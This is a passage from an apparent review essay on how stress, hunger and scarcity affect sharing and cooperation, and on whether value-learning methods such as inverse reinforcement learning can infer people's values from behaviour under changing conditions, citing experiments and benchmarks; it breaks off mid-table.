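Reminders are harder still to interpret. They typically get people to think about scarcity, for instance by recalling a time when they lacked something. Cui and colleagues note that such methods do not always involve any actual resource, and that people's life histories may affect their responses. Oddly, reminders had at least as large an effect as a real lack of money, although the difference could be due to chance. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected. The question is not settled, since Børsting, Elbæk and colleagues (2024, cited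 by Civai and colleagues) reported that resource constraints biased attention but decreased unethical behaviour.

### Stress

In the early twentieth century, the physiologist Walter Cannon argued that danger prepares the body for "fight or flight". In 2000 the psychologist Shelley Taylor and her colleagues proposed a second response, "tend and befriend", in which people under threat protect their children and seek allies. They thought it applied mainly to women.

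Von Dawans and colleagues (2012), in *The Social Dimension of Stress Reactivity*, tested whether men respond this way too. They assigned 67 male students in Zurich either to give speeches and do mental arithmetic in front of a panel, or to read aloud quietly and do easy counting. Both groups then played games for money with anonymous partners who had done neither. Stress increased trust by 0.62 standard deviations, trustworthiness by 0.60 and sharing by 0.57. It had no clear effect on punishment or on willingness to gamble. Both groups did equally well on an attention test, so distraction alone does not explain why the stressed men were less selfish.

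The sample was too small for these figures to be reliable. With 67 people in two groups, a difference has to reach about half a standard deviation before the usual tests can distinguish it from chance. A study this small can therefore detect only effects that look large, and some of those look large by chance. The men also went through the procedure in groups of six, so an event in one room could affect six results at once.

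Other experiments found different effects. *The effects of stress and affiliation on social decision-making* (Steinbeis, Engert and colleagues, 2015) found that stress reduced both trust and costly punishment in an experiment with 145 men. In *Acute stress reduces effortful prosocial behaviour* (Forbes and colleagues, 2024), people were asked to make a physical effort to earn money for themselves or for someone else, and stress made them less willing to do it for the other person. By contrast, *Social Value Orientation Moderated the Effect of Acute Stress on Individuals' Prosocial Behaviors* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2022) reported that stress made people more prosocial overall, based on a dictator game and a third-party punishment game with 81 participants. But the stressed participants had spoken to other people while the unstressed ones sat quietly, so speaking, rather than stress, could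 explain the difference.

The best summary of the research on stress is *Does stress make us more—or less—prosocial?* (Nitschke, Forbes and Lamm, 2022), a meta-analysis of 23 studies with 2,197 participants. The average effect of stress was −0.06 standard deviations on prosocial behaviour and −0.11 on costly punishment, and neither was clearly different from zero. A 2024 meta-analysis by Chrusciel and colleagues also found no consistent effect.

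#### Timing and recipients

An average near zero could hide opposite effects at different times after stress, but Nitschke and colleagues found that the delay between the stress and the game made no difference. Timing might have mattered because the body releases noradrenaline almost at once under stress, while cortisol peaks 20 to 30 minutes later. Some researchers have linked noradrenaline to aggression and cortisol to generosity, so people might have been hostile at first and kinder later. Nitschke and colleagues did find some differences depending on whether the money went to a person or a charity, and on how complex the decision was.

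The recipient's closeness to the giver may matter more. Schweda, Faber and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of psychosocial stress on intergroup resource allocation*, cite an earlier experiment in which stress made men more generous to friends and relatives but not to strangers. Their own study, with 202 men and women, tested whether stress makes people help their own group more and harm a rival group more. Stress had no clear effect on either. But the groups consisted of strangers who supposedly shared or opposed the participant's political views, and shared politics is a much weaker tie than friendship.

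In *Tend-and-befriend toward peers, fight-or-flight toward stressors*, Oswald, Dvorak and colleagues (2026) had 121 stressed people play with other participants and with members of the silent, white-coated panel that had stressed them. On average, they chose to share 2.83 times out of four with a fellow participant and 2.27 times with a panel member. There was no unstressed group, so we can't tell how much of this difference was due to stress. Unstressed people might also share more with a fellow participant than with a panel member.

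These games also include nobody in obvious danger. *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations* argues that stress can promote helping when someone needs help immediately. A student dividing coins with an anonymous partner doesn't know what the partner needs, unlike someone who hears a neighbour shouting under rubble. The small average effect in games is therefore weak evidence against the surge of help that sociologists have described after disasters.

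### Hunger

*Acute hunger does not always undermine prosociality* (Häusser, Stahlecker and colleagues, 2019) reports some of the most careful tests of hunger and sharing. In its two laboratory experiments, participants ate nothing after ten in the evening. The next day, the researchers fed a randomly chosen half before everyone played games that measured sharing.

The first experiment had 62 participants. In one game, two players did best if both cooperated, but a player who cooperated alone lost out. Thirty of the 31 hungry participants cooperated, compared with 25 of the 31 who had eaten. In the second experiment, with 103 participants, hungry participants contributed about 5% less to a public goods game and offered about 6% less in an ultimatum game. None of these differences was clear once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

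They also surveyed 267 students during lectures and tested 363 people outside a cafeteria, some before lunch and some after. The people waiting for lunch were much hungrier than those who had eaten, but the two groups' willingness to share money or food was almost the same. The food version is the stronger test, because food is worth more to a hungry person. But people chose when to eat, so they were not randomly assigned to the two groups.

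Across all four studies, hunger reduced prosocial behaviour by 0.108 standard deviations when the other person could not affect the outcome. When both people's choices affected the outcome, hungry people were more prosocial by 0.076 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missing a meal therefore makes people at most very slightly less generous.

Strong hunger may affect people's choices differently from mild hunger. *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger on Choice Behavior* found that people who were very hungry or very full, by physiological measures, rejected more unfair offers than mildly hungry people did. A researcher who tested only full and mildly hungry people would have concluded that hunger makes people more willing to accept unfair offers.

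Häusser and colleagues also asked 197 people how they thought hunger affects behaviour, and most expected it to make people much less generous. This belief could add to the harm of a real shortage if it leads people to hide their food from neighbours who would have shared.

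## What behaviour can reveal about values when conditions change

An experimenter can give half the participants breakfast and leave the rest hungry. A value learner seldom has that control, so it must infer what people care about from records of what they did in conditions that nobody designed for the purpose. Whether it can do so depends partly on a mathematical question, which is whether the values are identifiable. They are identifiable if the available kind of data, in unlimited amounts, could single out one explanation. If they are not, collecting more records of the same kind will not help.

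### Noisy choice and stress

Nobody picks the best option every time, so most methods assume only that people pick better options more often than worse ones. In the standard model, the probability that a person chooses option *x* is proportional to the exponential of its reward, *R*(*x*), times a rationality parameter, β:

P(*x*) = exp(β*R*(*x*)) / Σ exp(β*R*(*x*′)),

where the sum covers every available option *x*′. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they choose the best option almost every time.

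Suppose a woman values giving her neighbour a bag of rice one unit more than keeping it. With β = 2 she gives in 88% of weeks, and with β = 0.5 in 62%. The obvious way to represent stress in this model is a lower β. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that more noise flattens out a person's choices. But it never reverses them, so however low β falls, the woman still gives at least half the time. If she is so worried about the rent that she forgets in four weeks out of five, no value of β can reconcile her record with a preference for giving, and the learner will conclude that she would rather keep the rice.

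The model therefore assumes that stress makes people erratic but not biased, which is doubtful because narrowed attention and reliance on habit both push choices in a consistent direction. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues more generally that human errors are often systematic, and that a person who repeats the same mistake will mislead a learner that expects random ones.

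A learner can also mistake noise for a weak preference. A woman who gives in 62% of weeks could equally have β = 0.5 and gain one unit from giving, or have β = 2 and gain a quarter of a unit. If stress lowered her β from 2 to 0.5 without changing her preference, a learner that kept β fixed at its calm-month value of 2 would infer that her preference for giving had fallen by three-quarters.

Economists use the same formula but explain it differently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews the two fields side by side. In the economists' version, people make no mistakes, and their choices only look random because they respond to things the observer can't see, such as a sick child. Both versions can fit the same record, but they have different practical implications. A helpful system should remind the woman if she missed a Friday by mistake,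 but leave her alone if she had a good reason.

### The same concern in three situations

Behaviour can mislead even when a person makes no mistakes at all. Suppose the woman has income *y* and gives an amount *g* to a neighbour who already has *n*. She chooses *g* to maximise

ln(*y* − *g*) + *a* · ln(*n* + *g*).

The weight *a* is how much she cares about the neighbour's consumption relative to her own. The logarithms give both people a falling marginal utility. At the best gift, the last unit she gives up matters exactly as much to her as the neighbour's gain does, which means that 1/(*y* − *g*) = *a*/(*n* + *g*). Solving for *g* gives

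*g* = (*ay* − *n*)/(1 + *a*),

and she gives nothing if this is negative. With *a* = 0.5 throughout, she behaves like this:

| Situation | Her income, *y* | What the neighbour has, *n* | Gift, *g* | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good year | 10 | 2 | 2 | 20% |
| Only she loses income | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Both become poorer | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 25% |

Her values are the same in every row, but someone who compared the first two rows would say that hardship had made her selfish, and someone who compared the first and third might say that it had made her more generous. A difference in circumstances, rather than in values, could also explain why property damage and other people's distress had opposite effects on giving after Cyclone Pam.

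To infer her values, a learner can rearrange the formula to get *a* = (*n* + *g*)/(*y* − *g*). In the third row this gives 1.5/3 = 0.5, which is correct. But the neighbour is poorer in that row too, and a learner that still used *n* = 2 would get 3/3 = 1, which would mean that she now cares about the neighbour as much as she cares about herself. A mistaken belief of her own could lead to the same error. If she had heard a false rumour that the neighbour was down to 0.5, she would give 1, and a learner using the true value of *n* would again overestimate her concern.

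When she gives nothing, the learner finds out much less. Giving nothing is the best choice for anyone whose *a* is at most *n*/*y*, which is 0.5 in the second row. She might care half as much about her neighbour as about herself, not care at all, or be glad to see the neighbour go hungry. But a learner that missed her loss of income and assumed that *y* was still 10 would conclude that *a* is at most 0.2, which rules out the true value.

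Adding noise to this example makes the woman in the second row give more. If she can give only whole units and chooses by the noisy formula, her average gift is about 0.56 when β is 5 and 1.16 when β is 1. Her best gift is zero and she cannot give less than that, so every mistake she makes is a gift. A learner that represented stress as noise would therefore predict that stress makes the poorest people more generous, but that prediction mostly reflects the formula rather than how poor people behave.

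### Many rewards for one behaviour

The rice example has one unknown number, but a learner usually starts with far more unknowns. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions for which a given pattern of behaviour is best. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate this result as a list of inequalities, under which each action the person passed over must have been no better than the one they took. Any reward function that satisfies them all remains possible, and there may be infinitely many.

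Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh point out that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four outcomes lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, just as counting in dollars or cents makes no difference to a shopper. The rest matters because reward functions that fit a person's present behaviour equally well can imply different behaviour later.

Cao and colleagues worked out what remains unknown when people choose noisily. Suppose the learner knows exactly how often a person takes each available action in each situation, or state, and where each action leads. Write π(*a*|*s*) for the probability of action *a* in state *s*, and *T*(*s*′|*s*,*a*) for the probability that it leads to state *s*′. (Here *a* is an action, not the weight on the neighbour.) Let λ be the amount of noise, equal to 1/β, and let γ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of reward in the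 next period. Then for any function *v* at all, the reward function

*f*(*s*,*a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ Σ *T*(*s*′|*s*,*a*) *v*(*s*′)

produces exactly the observed behaviour. The function *v* stands for how good it is to be in a state, counting everything that may follow from it, and behaviour leaves it completely open. With three states and two actions in each, there are six rewards to find, and the person's behaviour supplies only three independent numbers.

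The learner can't separate what a person gets out of an act now from what they expect to gain by it later. The woman may give rice because she wants her neighbour to eat, or because she wants to be owed a favour when the lean season comes. Field researchers have the same difficulty explaining why the war victims in Sierra Leone went to more community meetings.

Rawat and Rust describe an extreme case, in which the learner sets *v* to zero and treats the logarithm of how often people do something as the reward for doing it. This fits any behaviour perfectly but is useless once conditions change, because the reward only records habits. A learner that took "gives away a fifth of her income" as the woman's value would predict a gift of 0.8 in both bad years in the table, but she gives 0 in one and 1 in the other.

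The ambiguity causes little harm while conditions stay much the same. Rawat and Rust report that inferring travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. The improvement did not depend on knowing, for example, whether people avoided a hill because they disliked the effort or feared for their brakes.

### What a change of conditions adds

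Watching the same person in different conditions can remove some of the ambiguity about what they value. Amin and Singh illustrate this with an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square marked *x*. The agent may like only *x*, or it may also like a square *y* that lies on the way. The experimenter can find out by moving the walls. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that it likes *y*. In another, *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most four, and the agent settles for *y*, which shows roughly how much it likes *y* relative to *x*.

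Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who could rearrange the agent's world at will would need very few experiments, because the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. In their simulations of 100-square mazes with rewards of up to 10, the best of the many single-maze methods they tried still had an average worst error of more than 5. Amin, Jiang and Singh point out in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that if the learner sees only one environment, ambiguity about the person's rewards remains even when the person actively tries to clear it up.

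Hardship also changes the options people have, so a failed harvest could be useful to a value learner because it shows what people do when their old options are gone. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are enough to determine a noisy chooser's reward function, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two, or in some cases if only the discount factors differ. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this condition into a test that researchers can run. They set up linear equations for the unknown values of the states in both environments. If there are *N* states, 2*N* − 1 of the equations must be independent.

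Rolland and colleagues usually speak of several experts in different environments, but they note that one person whose environment changes over time would also work. The Afghan farmers whom Bartoš tested before and after the harvest are close to this case.

They also found that if part of the situation, such as the weather, is beyond the person's control, no number of environments will determine the whole reward function. One reason is that a farmer may hate drought, but if she can do nothing about the rain, her hatred of drought never affects her choices. Her choices can show what she would give up for her neighbour in a dry year, but not how much worse a dry year is for her than a wet one.

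A learner can sometimes predict behaviour in new conditions even when it cannot identify the reward function. In one of their simulations, an agent crossed a grid while a wind it could not control pushed it about. After seeing agents in four environments with different winds, the learner still could not identify the reward function, but it could work out the best behaviour under winds it had never seen. That may be enough for someone planning relief, who needs to know who will share food in the next drought more than how bad the drought will feel.

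Another remedy is to restrict the reward function in advance. Rolland and colleagues show that a learner needs less variety if the reward is known to be a weighted sum of a few given features. In a simulated firm with 400 possible states, two environments were not enough to determine the reward function on their own, but they were enough to recover it exactly once its three features were known. The rice example also restricts the reward function, by assuming that the woman cares only about her own consumption and her neighbour's. If she also fears gossip, a learner with just those two features will mistake the fear for kindness.

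### The assumption that values stay fixed

These results all require the reward function to be the same in every environment. But researchers who study scarcity are trying to find out whether people in hardship keep the values they had before. A learner that uses behaviour during a famine to identify people's values, and treats those values as unchanged by the famine, has assumed an answer to that question.

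The rice example shows how much depends on this. Suppose the learner does not know what the neighbour has. It sees the woman give 2 when her income is 10, and 4 when her income is 16. If *a* and *n* are the same both times, only one answer fits: *n* = 2 and *a* = 0.5. If *a* may differ between the two occasions, every row below fits perfectly:

| Assumed *n* | *a* at income 10 | *a* at income 16 | Apparent effect of more income |
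|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 | She cares more |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | No change |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.83 | She cares less |

The learner has to assume that her values are stable to pick out the middle row, so it can't use that row as evidence that they are stable.

A third observation can test the account. With *a* fixed at 0.5 and *n* at 2, each extra unit of income raises her gift by a third of a unit, so at an income of 7 she should give 1. If she gives nothing, something in the account is wrong. This outcome is consistent with the theorem of Cao and colleagues, under which the common reward function either is determined up to a constant or does not exist. But a failed test does not show which part of the account is wrong. Her concern may have changed, the neighbour may have found work, or the logarithms may poorly describe what an extra bag of rice is worth.

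If she does give 1, the stable account has passed a test that it could have failed. Her gift doesn't test an account in which her values change freely, because a model with a new weight for every condition can fit any gift. With *n* = 6, we would set *a* to 1.17 at an income of 7, and with *n* = 0, to 0.17. Because the weight can change again in the next condition, the model cannot predict her next gift.

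State-dependent values are different because the weight has to follow a fixed rule. If *a* rises or falls in a straight line with income, the learner has three numbers to find: the line's height, its slope and *n*. Data from a fourth income would then usually be enough to contradict a wrong rule. With records from enough different conditions, researchers can therefore compare fixed values with a particular kind of state-dependent values, but not with the bare claim that hardship changes people.

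Real studies seldom have enough conditions. For instance, the estimate of altruism in the envelope experiment depended on an assumption about payday that four weeks of returns could not test.

Economists often assume without much worry that values are fixed. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The researchers used car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate what they wanted, then used those estimates to predict what would happen under a lower tax. This works if the tax changes what people can afford but not what they want. That is reasonable to assume about a car tax, but it is a much bigger assumption that a year of hunger would leave people's wants unchanged.

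Beliefs raise a similar problem. According to Rawat and Rust, economists commonly assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen match the true probabilities. Researchers can sometimes infer beliefs from behaviour instead, but then they need to know the reward. One study did this with professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game, to find out how they thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. After a disaster, a learner often knows neither people's beliefs, because they act on rumours, nor their values, which it is trying to infer.

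### Mistakes and values

So far the learner has known how people turn their values into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what happens if it has to learn that too. They split a person into a reward function and a "planner", which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including the person's biases and lapses. The learner sees only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function fits any behaviour, because one can always define a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants.

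The usual response to a result like this is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that here simplicity makes things worse. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that could describe it. Three absurd explanations then come out among the simplest:

- The woman wants nothing in particular, and just happens to behave as she does.
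- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing, and she does it perfectly.
- At every moment she wants to do anything but what she is doing, and she fails perfectly.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of her behaviour. A sensible explanation is longer because it also has to specify which of her acts were mistakes and how bad they were. But any sensible explanation has a mirror image of about the same length, in which she wants the opposite and fails at it as reliably as she succeeds in the original. On that account, she has resented her neighbour for years and, until the week she stopped, brought rice only because she was bad at acting on her resentment.

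Observing a person in more environments may not reveal what she values, because the hypothesis that she wants whatever she does fits her behaviour in a good year, a famine or any other environment. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as a mistake, and that no amount of observation could supply them.

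Parts of the argument are less secure than the one-line proof. The claim about simplicity depends on using a reasonable programming language, which has no settled definition. The case that sensible explanations are long is mostly qualitative. One example is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to say how strong such effects are for each kind of good.

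One might also object that people judge each other's motives every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and take it to show that people share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. If the woman bursts into tears on Saturday because she has remembered the rice, her friends will conclude that she forgot and still cares, because they assume that such tears mean regret. But her tears are only more behaviour, and someone who rejected that assumption could say that she wanted to be seen crying.

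The result matters more for scarcity because the competing explanations are all sensible, whereas nobody is likely to build a learner that assumes people want the opposite of what they pursue. Under stress, one person may care less about others, while another may care as much as ever but be worse at acting on it. If the two behave alike in every condition, a learner can distinguish them only by its existing assumptions about stress. Armstrong and Mindermann add that asking people will not completely settle which explanation is right, because people's judgements about their own values can shift with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

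### Small errors in the model

A learner with reasonable assumptions will still get some details wrong. Fitting data with a wrong model of how people choose is called misspecification. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a small error in the model is not guaranteed in general to cause only a small error in the inferred values.

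They measure the distance between the true reward function and the inferred one on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the two rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order, and 0.5 if they are almost unrelated. They then ask how large the distance could become when one part of the learner's model is wrong.

A wrong β is harmless by this measure, because it scales every reward by the same factor and so leaves the order unchanged. In the rice example, the woman's own consumption and her neighbour's would both count for more, or both for less, and *a* would not change. The problem described earlier arises only when β changes between conditions and the learner compares how strong people's preferences look in each.

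Any error in the discount factor removes the guarantee, because there are then reward functions for which the distance is at least 0.5. Suppose a farmer gives up 100 units to help a neighbour now, and the neighbour will return help worth 104 next season. The farmer's discount factor is 0.95, so the returned help is worth 98.8 to him today. He helps anyway, so he must care about his neighbour enough to make up the missing 1.2. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.97 values the returned help at 100.9, and so infers that self-interest is reason enough to help and that the farmer might even slightly dislike his neighbour. The small error in the discount factor changes the value of the returned help by about 2.1, which is more than the 1.2 that revealed the farmer's concern for his neighbour.

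Disasters may well change how patient people are, but studies of patience after the 2004 tsunami produced conflicting findings, so a learner has no simple correction to apply.

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about what actions lead to. Again, any error, however small, removes the guarantee. They also cite work by Freedman and colleagues on learners that are wrong about which options people had, an error that in some cases has catastrophic effects on the inferred reward. A learner makes this error if it assumes a woman had rice to spare when her sack was empty, and records of hardship rarely list what food people had.

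These worst-case results show that a slightly wrong model can lead to a very wrong reward function, but only experiments with actual learners can show how often this happens. Skalse and Abate suggest that a learner might avoid the worst errors by considering a smaller range of reward functions from the start. That helps only if the range still includes the person's true values, and it is hard to know in advance which values to exclude for people in a famine.

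## Experiments with systems that learn values from behaviour

Most experiments on value learners use simulated people, because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the learner's answer. Researchers write a reward function, program an agent to pursue it with a human weakness such as short-sightedness, and show the learner only what the agent does. They can then measure how far the inferred reward is from the one they wrote.

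### Simulated people with biases

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a learner could work out people's biases from data. Their agents moved around a 14-by-14 grid with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to small rewards nearby, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the agents also chose noisily. The learner inferred the rewards and used them to plan the best route, and its score was the share of the available reward that this route would earn.

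| What the learner assumed or knew | Average score |
|---|---|
| The agent plans perfectly | 67% |
| The agent is noisily rational | 80% |
| The agent plans almost perfectly, with a bias to be learned | 86% |
| The true rewards in some earlier tasks | 90% |
| Only that the agent plans the same way in every task | 3% |

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof would lead us to expect the 3% from a learner that assumes almost nothing. Yet this learner best predicted the agents' moves when the walls changed but the rewards stayed the same. For agents that planned perfectly, it predicted 72% of moves, compared with 64% for the learner that assumed near-perfect planning. A system can therefore predict people's behaviour fairly well in new surroundings even if it has learned almost nothing about what they want.

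The flexible learners also lost some performance because they used a neural network that only approximates planning. When the agents did plan perfectly, an exact calculation scored 98% and the flexible learners scored about 87%.

Biases can also be useful to a learner that knows about them. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated drivers merging into traffic. Far-sighted drivers merged in much the same way whether or not they cared about speed, so the learner could infer almost nothing from watching them. Short-sighted drivers swerved off the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed, and watching them gave the learner about half the information it needed to identify their preferences.

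But when the learner mistook biased people for noisily rational ones, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. A learner that assumed the right kind of bias often avoided this, even if it got the strength wrong. If hunger makes people think only about today, their choices may reveal a great deal about what they want most, but only to a learner that knows they have stopped planning ahead.

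*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) includes an experiment in which ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and a learner had to infer the pad's position from their steering. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers built a model that imitated this play, then gave the learner a series of assumptions about how the players steered, ranging from near-perfect piloting to the imitation. The closer the assumption was to how people really played, the more accurately the learner located the pad.

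This is more reassuring than the worst cases that Skalse and Abate described, in which a tiny error in the model ruins the inferred reward. But the learner in this game had to infer only one number, and the researchers assumed that behaviour was enough to identify it. A learner watching people in a famine would have to infer many more unknowns.

### People who are still learning

Most of these agents had a settled way of choosing, but people in a new disaster do not, because they still have to find out which shops are open, which officials keep their promises and how long a sack of rice lasts.

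*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) simulated agents that learned by trial and error on a small grid with two rewards. There were 25 possible combinations of rewards, so a random guess had a 4% chance of being right. A value learner that treated the agent as fully experienced gave the true combination a probability barely above 4%, even after 181 attempts by the agent. The earliest attempts misled it most. A value learner that modelled the agent as still learning usually did much better, even if its model of how the agent learned was somewhat wrong.

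A beginner's behaviour can also reveal preferences that an expert's doesn't. Suppose two buttons each produce an apple or a banana with equal chance. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so an observer can't tell from their choice which fruit they prefer. A beginner who gets an apple and presses the same button again probably likes apples. Similarly, a value learner may be able to infer people's preferences from what they repeat and what they give up in the first weeks after a flood, provided it doesn't treat their first attempts as settled habits.

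The 2026 paper by Abdel Sadek and colleagues uses mathematical proofs rather than an experiment to study the same problem. It considers two kinds of people. For the first kind, the average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can do almost as well as such a person just by copying their latest choice, but can't find out how much they value the alternatives.

The second kind keeps choosing noisily while their estimates of what each option is worth approach the truth. The observer can then recover the whole reward function from how often they choose each option. If *p*(*a*) is the share of the time they choose option *a*, the estimated reward is

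*R*(*a*) = (1/β) × (log *p*(*a*) − the average of log *p* over all options),

plus a constant that makes no difference to the comparison. For the woman who gave in 88% of weeks with β = 2, the formula correctly recovers her preference of one unit for giving. Her early mistakes distort this estimate, but they matter less as the record grows. If she learns fast enough, the average error roughly halves each time the record becomes four times as long.

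The observer must know β, and the woman must have tried every option at least once. Her true rewards must also stay the same while she learns them. A long shortage could break this last condition, because a bag of rice may become worth more to her each month as her savings run out.

### Fixed preferences and changing circumstances

In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) designed a learner for cases in which people's preferences stay fixed but their circumstances change. In their example, a kitchen robot's owner always cares about safety, but the robot's distance from the stove matters only when the stove is hot. Many earlier methods would have to learn a new reward function for the hot stove. Their learner keeps the owner's preferences and changes how much the distance counts.

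In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of features:

*R*(*s*) = θ₁φ′₁(*s*) + θ₂φ′₂(*s*) + …

Here *s* is the situation, and each θ is a fixed weight for how much the person cares about one feature. Each φ′ is a "calibrated feature", an ordinary measurement, such as distance from the stove, adjusted for context. When the stove is cold, the calibrated distance should be the same wherever the robot is.

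The method learns the calibrated features by having a person compare two situations on a single feature, such as keeping away from the stove. The person says which situation respects that feature better, or that the two are equal. The method learns the weights from which situation the person prefers overall.

The researchers first tested the method on simulated people, in tasks where a robot arm carried a block, a cup or a sharp utensil. They measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two situations. With five to ten questions about overall preferences, the method was up to 15% more accurate than methods that learned the effects of context indirectly, from overall preferences. It reached the same accuracy with about a tenth as many of these questions. The advantage was smaller when context affected all three features in a task.

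These simulated people had fixed weights and context-dependent features, as the method assumes. The results show that the method is efficient when this assumption holds, but they are not evidence that it holds for real people.

Twelve real people then taught the system how far a robot should keep a utensil from a person, depending on the utensil's sharpness, and from a stove, depending on the heat. Each answered 100 questions about each feature. They then rated four unlabelled versions, one untrained and three trained on 25, 50 or 100 of their answers. They rated every trained version above the untrained one. Ratings rose between 25 and 50 answers and then levelled off.

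The participants also disagreed about how context should matter. Six of the twelve wanted roughly the same pattern for the robot's distance from a person, and the other six described five different variations. Given this much disagreement about a robot holding a knife, a single rule for how hunger affects everyone's priorities is unlikely to fit well.

In the rice example, the neighbour's food supply could be a feature, and the neighbour's hunger could be part of the context. The woman's concern for the neighbour would stay fixed, but an extra bag of rice would count for more when the neighbour had little. This is a reasonable way to represent marginal utility.

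The woman's own hunger is harder to classify. Suppose that on hungry days the neighbour's food matters half as much to her as usual. The method could model this by halving the calibrated feature and leaving her preference weight θ unchanged. Another learner could halve θ instead, which would mean that she cared half as much. Since the reward multiplies the feature by θ, both would predict the same choices. The method can therefore represent state-dependent values, but it represents them as fixed preferences in a changing context.

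The method also had trouble when a feature stopped mattering. It sometimes failed to learn that the distance from a cold stove was irrelevant, because too few of its randomly chosen examples covered such cases. Extreme hardship is also rare in most data, so a learner could make similar mistakes about it.

### The Deep Value Benchmark

Behaviour is especially ambiguous to a learner that has seen people only in good times. In a good year, a woman cares whether her neighbour eats, has rice to spare and always gives on Fridays. From any one of these facts, the learner could predict that she will give rice this Friday. In a bad year, she may have no rice but sit with the neighbour when he is ill, or share her firewood. A learner that has recognised her concern for the neighbour will expect such help, while one that has learned only that she gives rice will conclude that she has stopped caring.

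*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies a test with this structure to language models. It first ties a value to a surface feature, then separates the two. For example, a model might read several choices in which a user always prefers an AI assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. Either the value or the style could explain every choice. The model then has to predict whether the user would choose an assistant that avoids harm but writes informally, or one that promotes justice but writes formally.

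The researchers used 11 values, including fairness, keeping promises, tradition and concern for all people. Crowdworkers helped them select surface features that most people would consider trivial. They mainly measured the share of test questions on which the model followed the value. A model guessing at random would score 0.50, and one that always followed the surface feature would score 0.

The nine models averaged 0.30, and every one of them scored below chance. More examples did not help, since the score was about the same with 40 as with around five. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family. The score also depended on how the researchers asked:

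| Instruction to the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.30 |
| Reason step by step first | 0.25 |
| Follow the underlying value | 0.33 |

Step-by-step reasoning seems to have made the models do worse, because their explanations often mentioned the surface features. The models scored 0.51 for tradition and 0.42 for concern for all people, and did worst with keeping promises and self-improvement.

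When the researchers told the models which values the options expressed, the models matched them accurately. They could therefore recognise a value in an option but had trouble inferring that it was the reason for a user's choices.

The examples fit both explanations perfectly, so a score of 0.30 does not prove a mistake. Someone who has always chosen the formal assistant may care most about style. The benchmark would be more informative with a comparison to people who saw only the examples. The researchers tested people on the same kind of material, and 91% of those people's predictions followed the value, but they had been told in advance which value the user held, so nobody knows how often people would have worked out the value from the examples alone.

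The surface feature and the value also always go together in the examples, which is rare in ordinary life. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may score differently. The tested models learned about each user only from examples in the prompt, and training on a large record of choices might produce different results.

Real hardship separates values from surface features in a similar way. The Afghan farmers in Bartoš's study did less voluntary work in the lean season but gave about the same amount in the dictator game. A learner that had observed them only after the harvest and equated generosity with voluntary work would have wrongly predicted that they would share less in the lean season.

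The benchmark is easier than real life in one respect, because the user's values never change between the examples and the test, as they might in a famine. A model that scored 1.0 would be good at applying a value in new conditions, but it could still be wrong about people whose values had changed.

### Predicting what people do in hardship

Language models can often predict how people will behave. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tested them on 276 field experiments from economics and reported 78% accuracy. The models had more trouble with experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, all of which research on scarcity deals with.

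The closest tests on real disasters concern whether people leave or stay. In *From Perceptions to Decisions*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used surveys of survivors of three American wildfires. Their system, FLARE, has a language model estimate how threatened each person felt, then predict whether that person evacuated. It can also look up similar cases that it got wrong during training. They tested it on a mixture of the three fires, then trained it on one fire and tested it on another in a different state, using the Kincade Fire in California and the Marshall Fire in Colorado.

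| Method | Accuracy, fires mixed | Trained on Marshall, tested on Kincade | Trained on Kincade, tested on Marshall |
|---|---|---|---|
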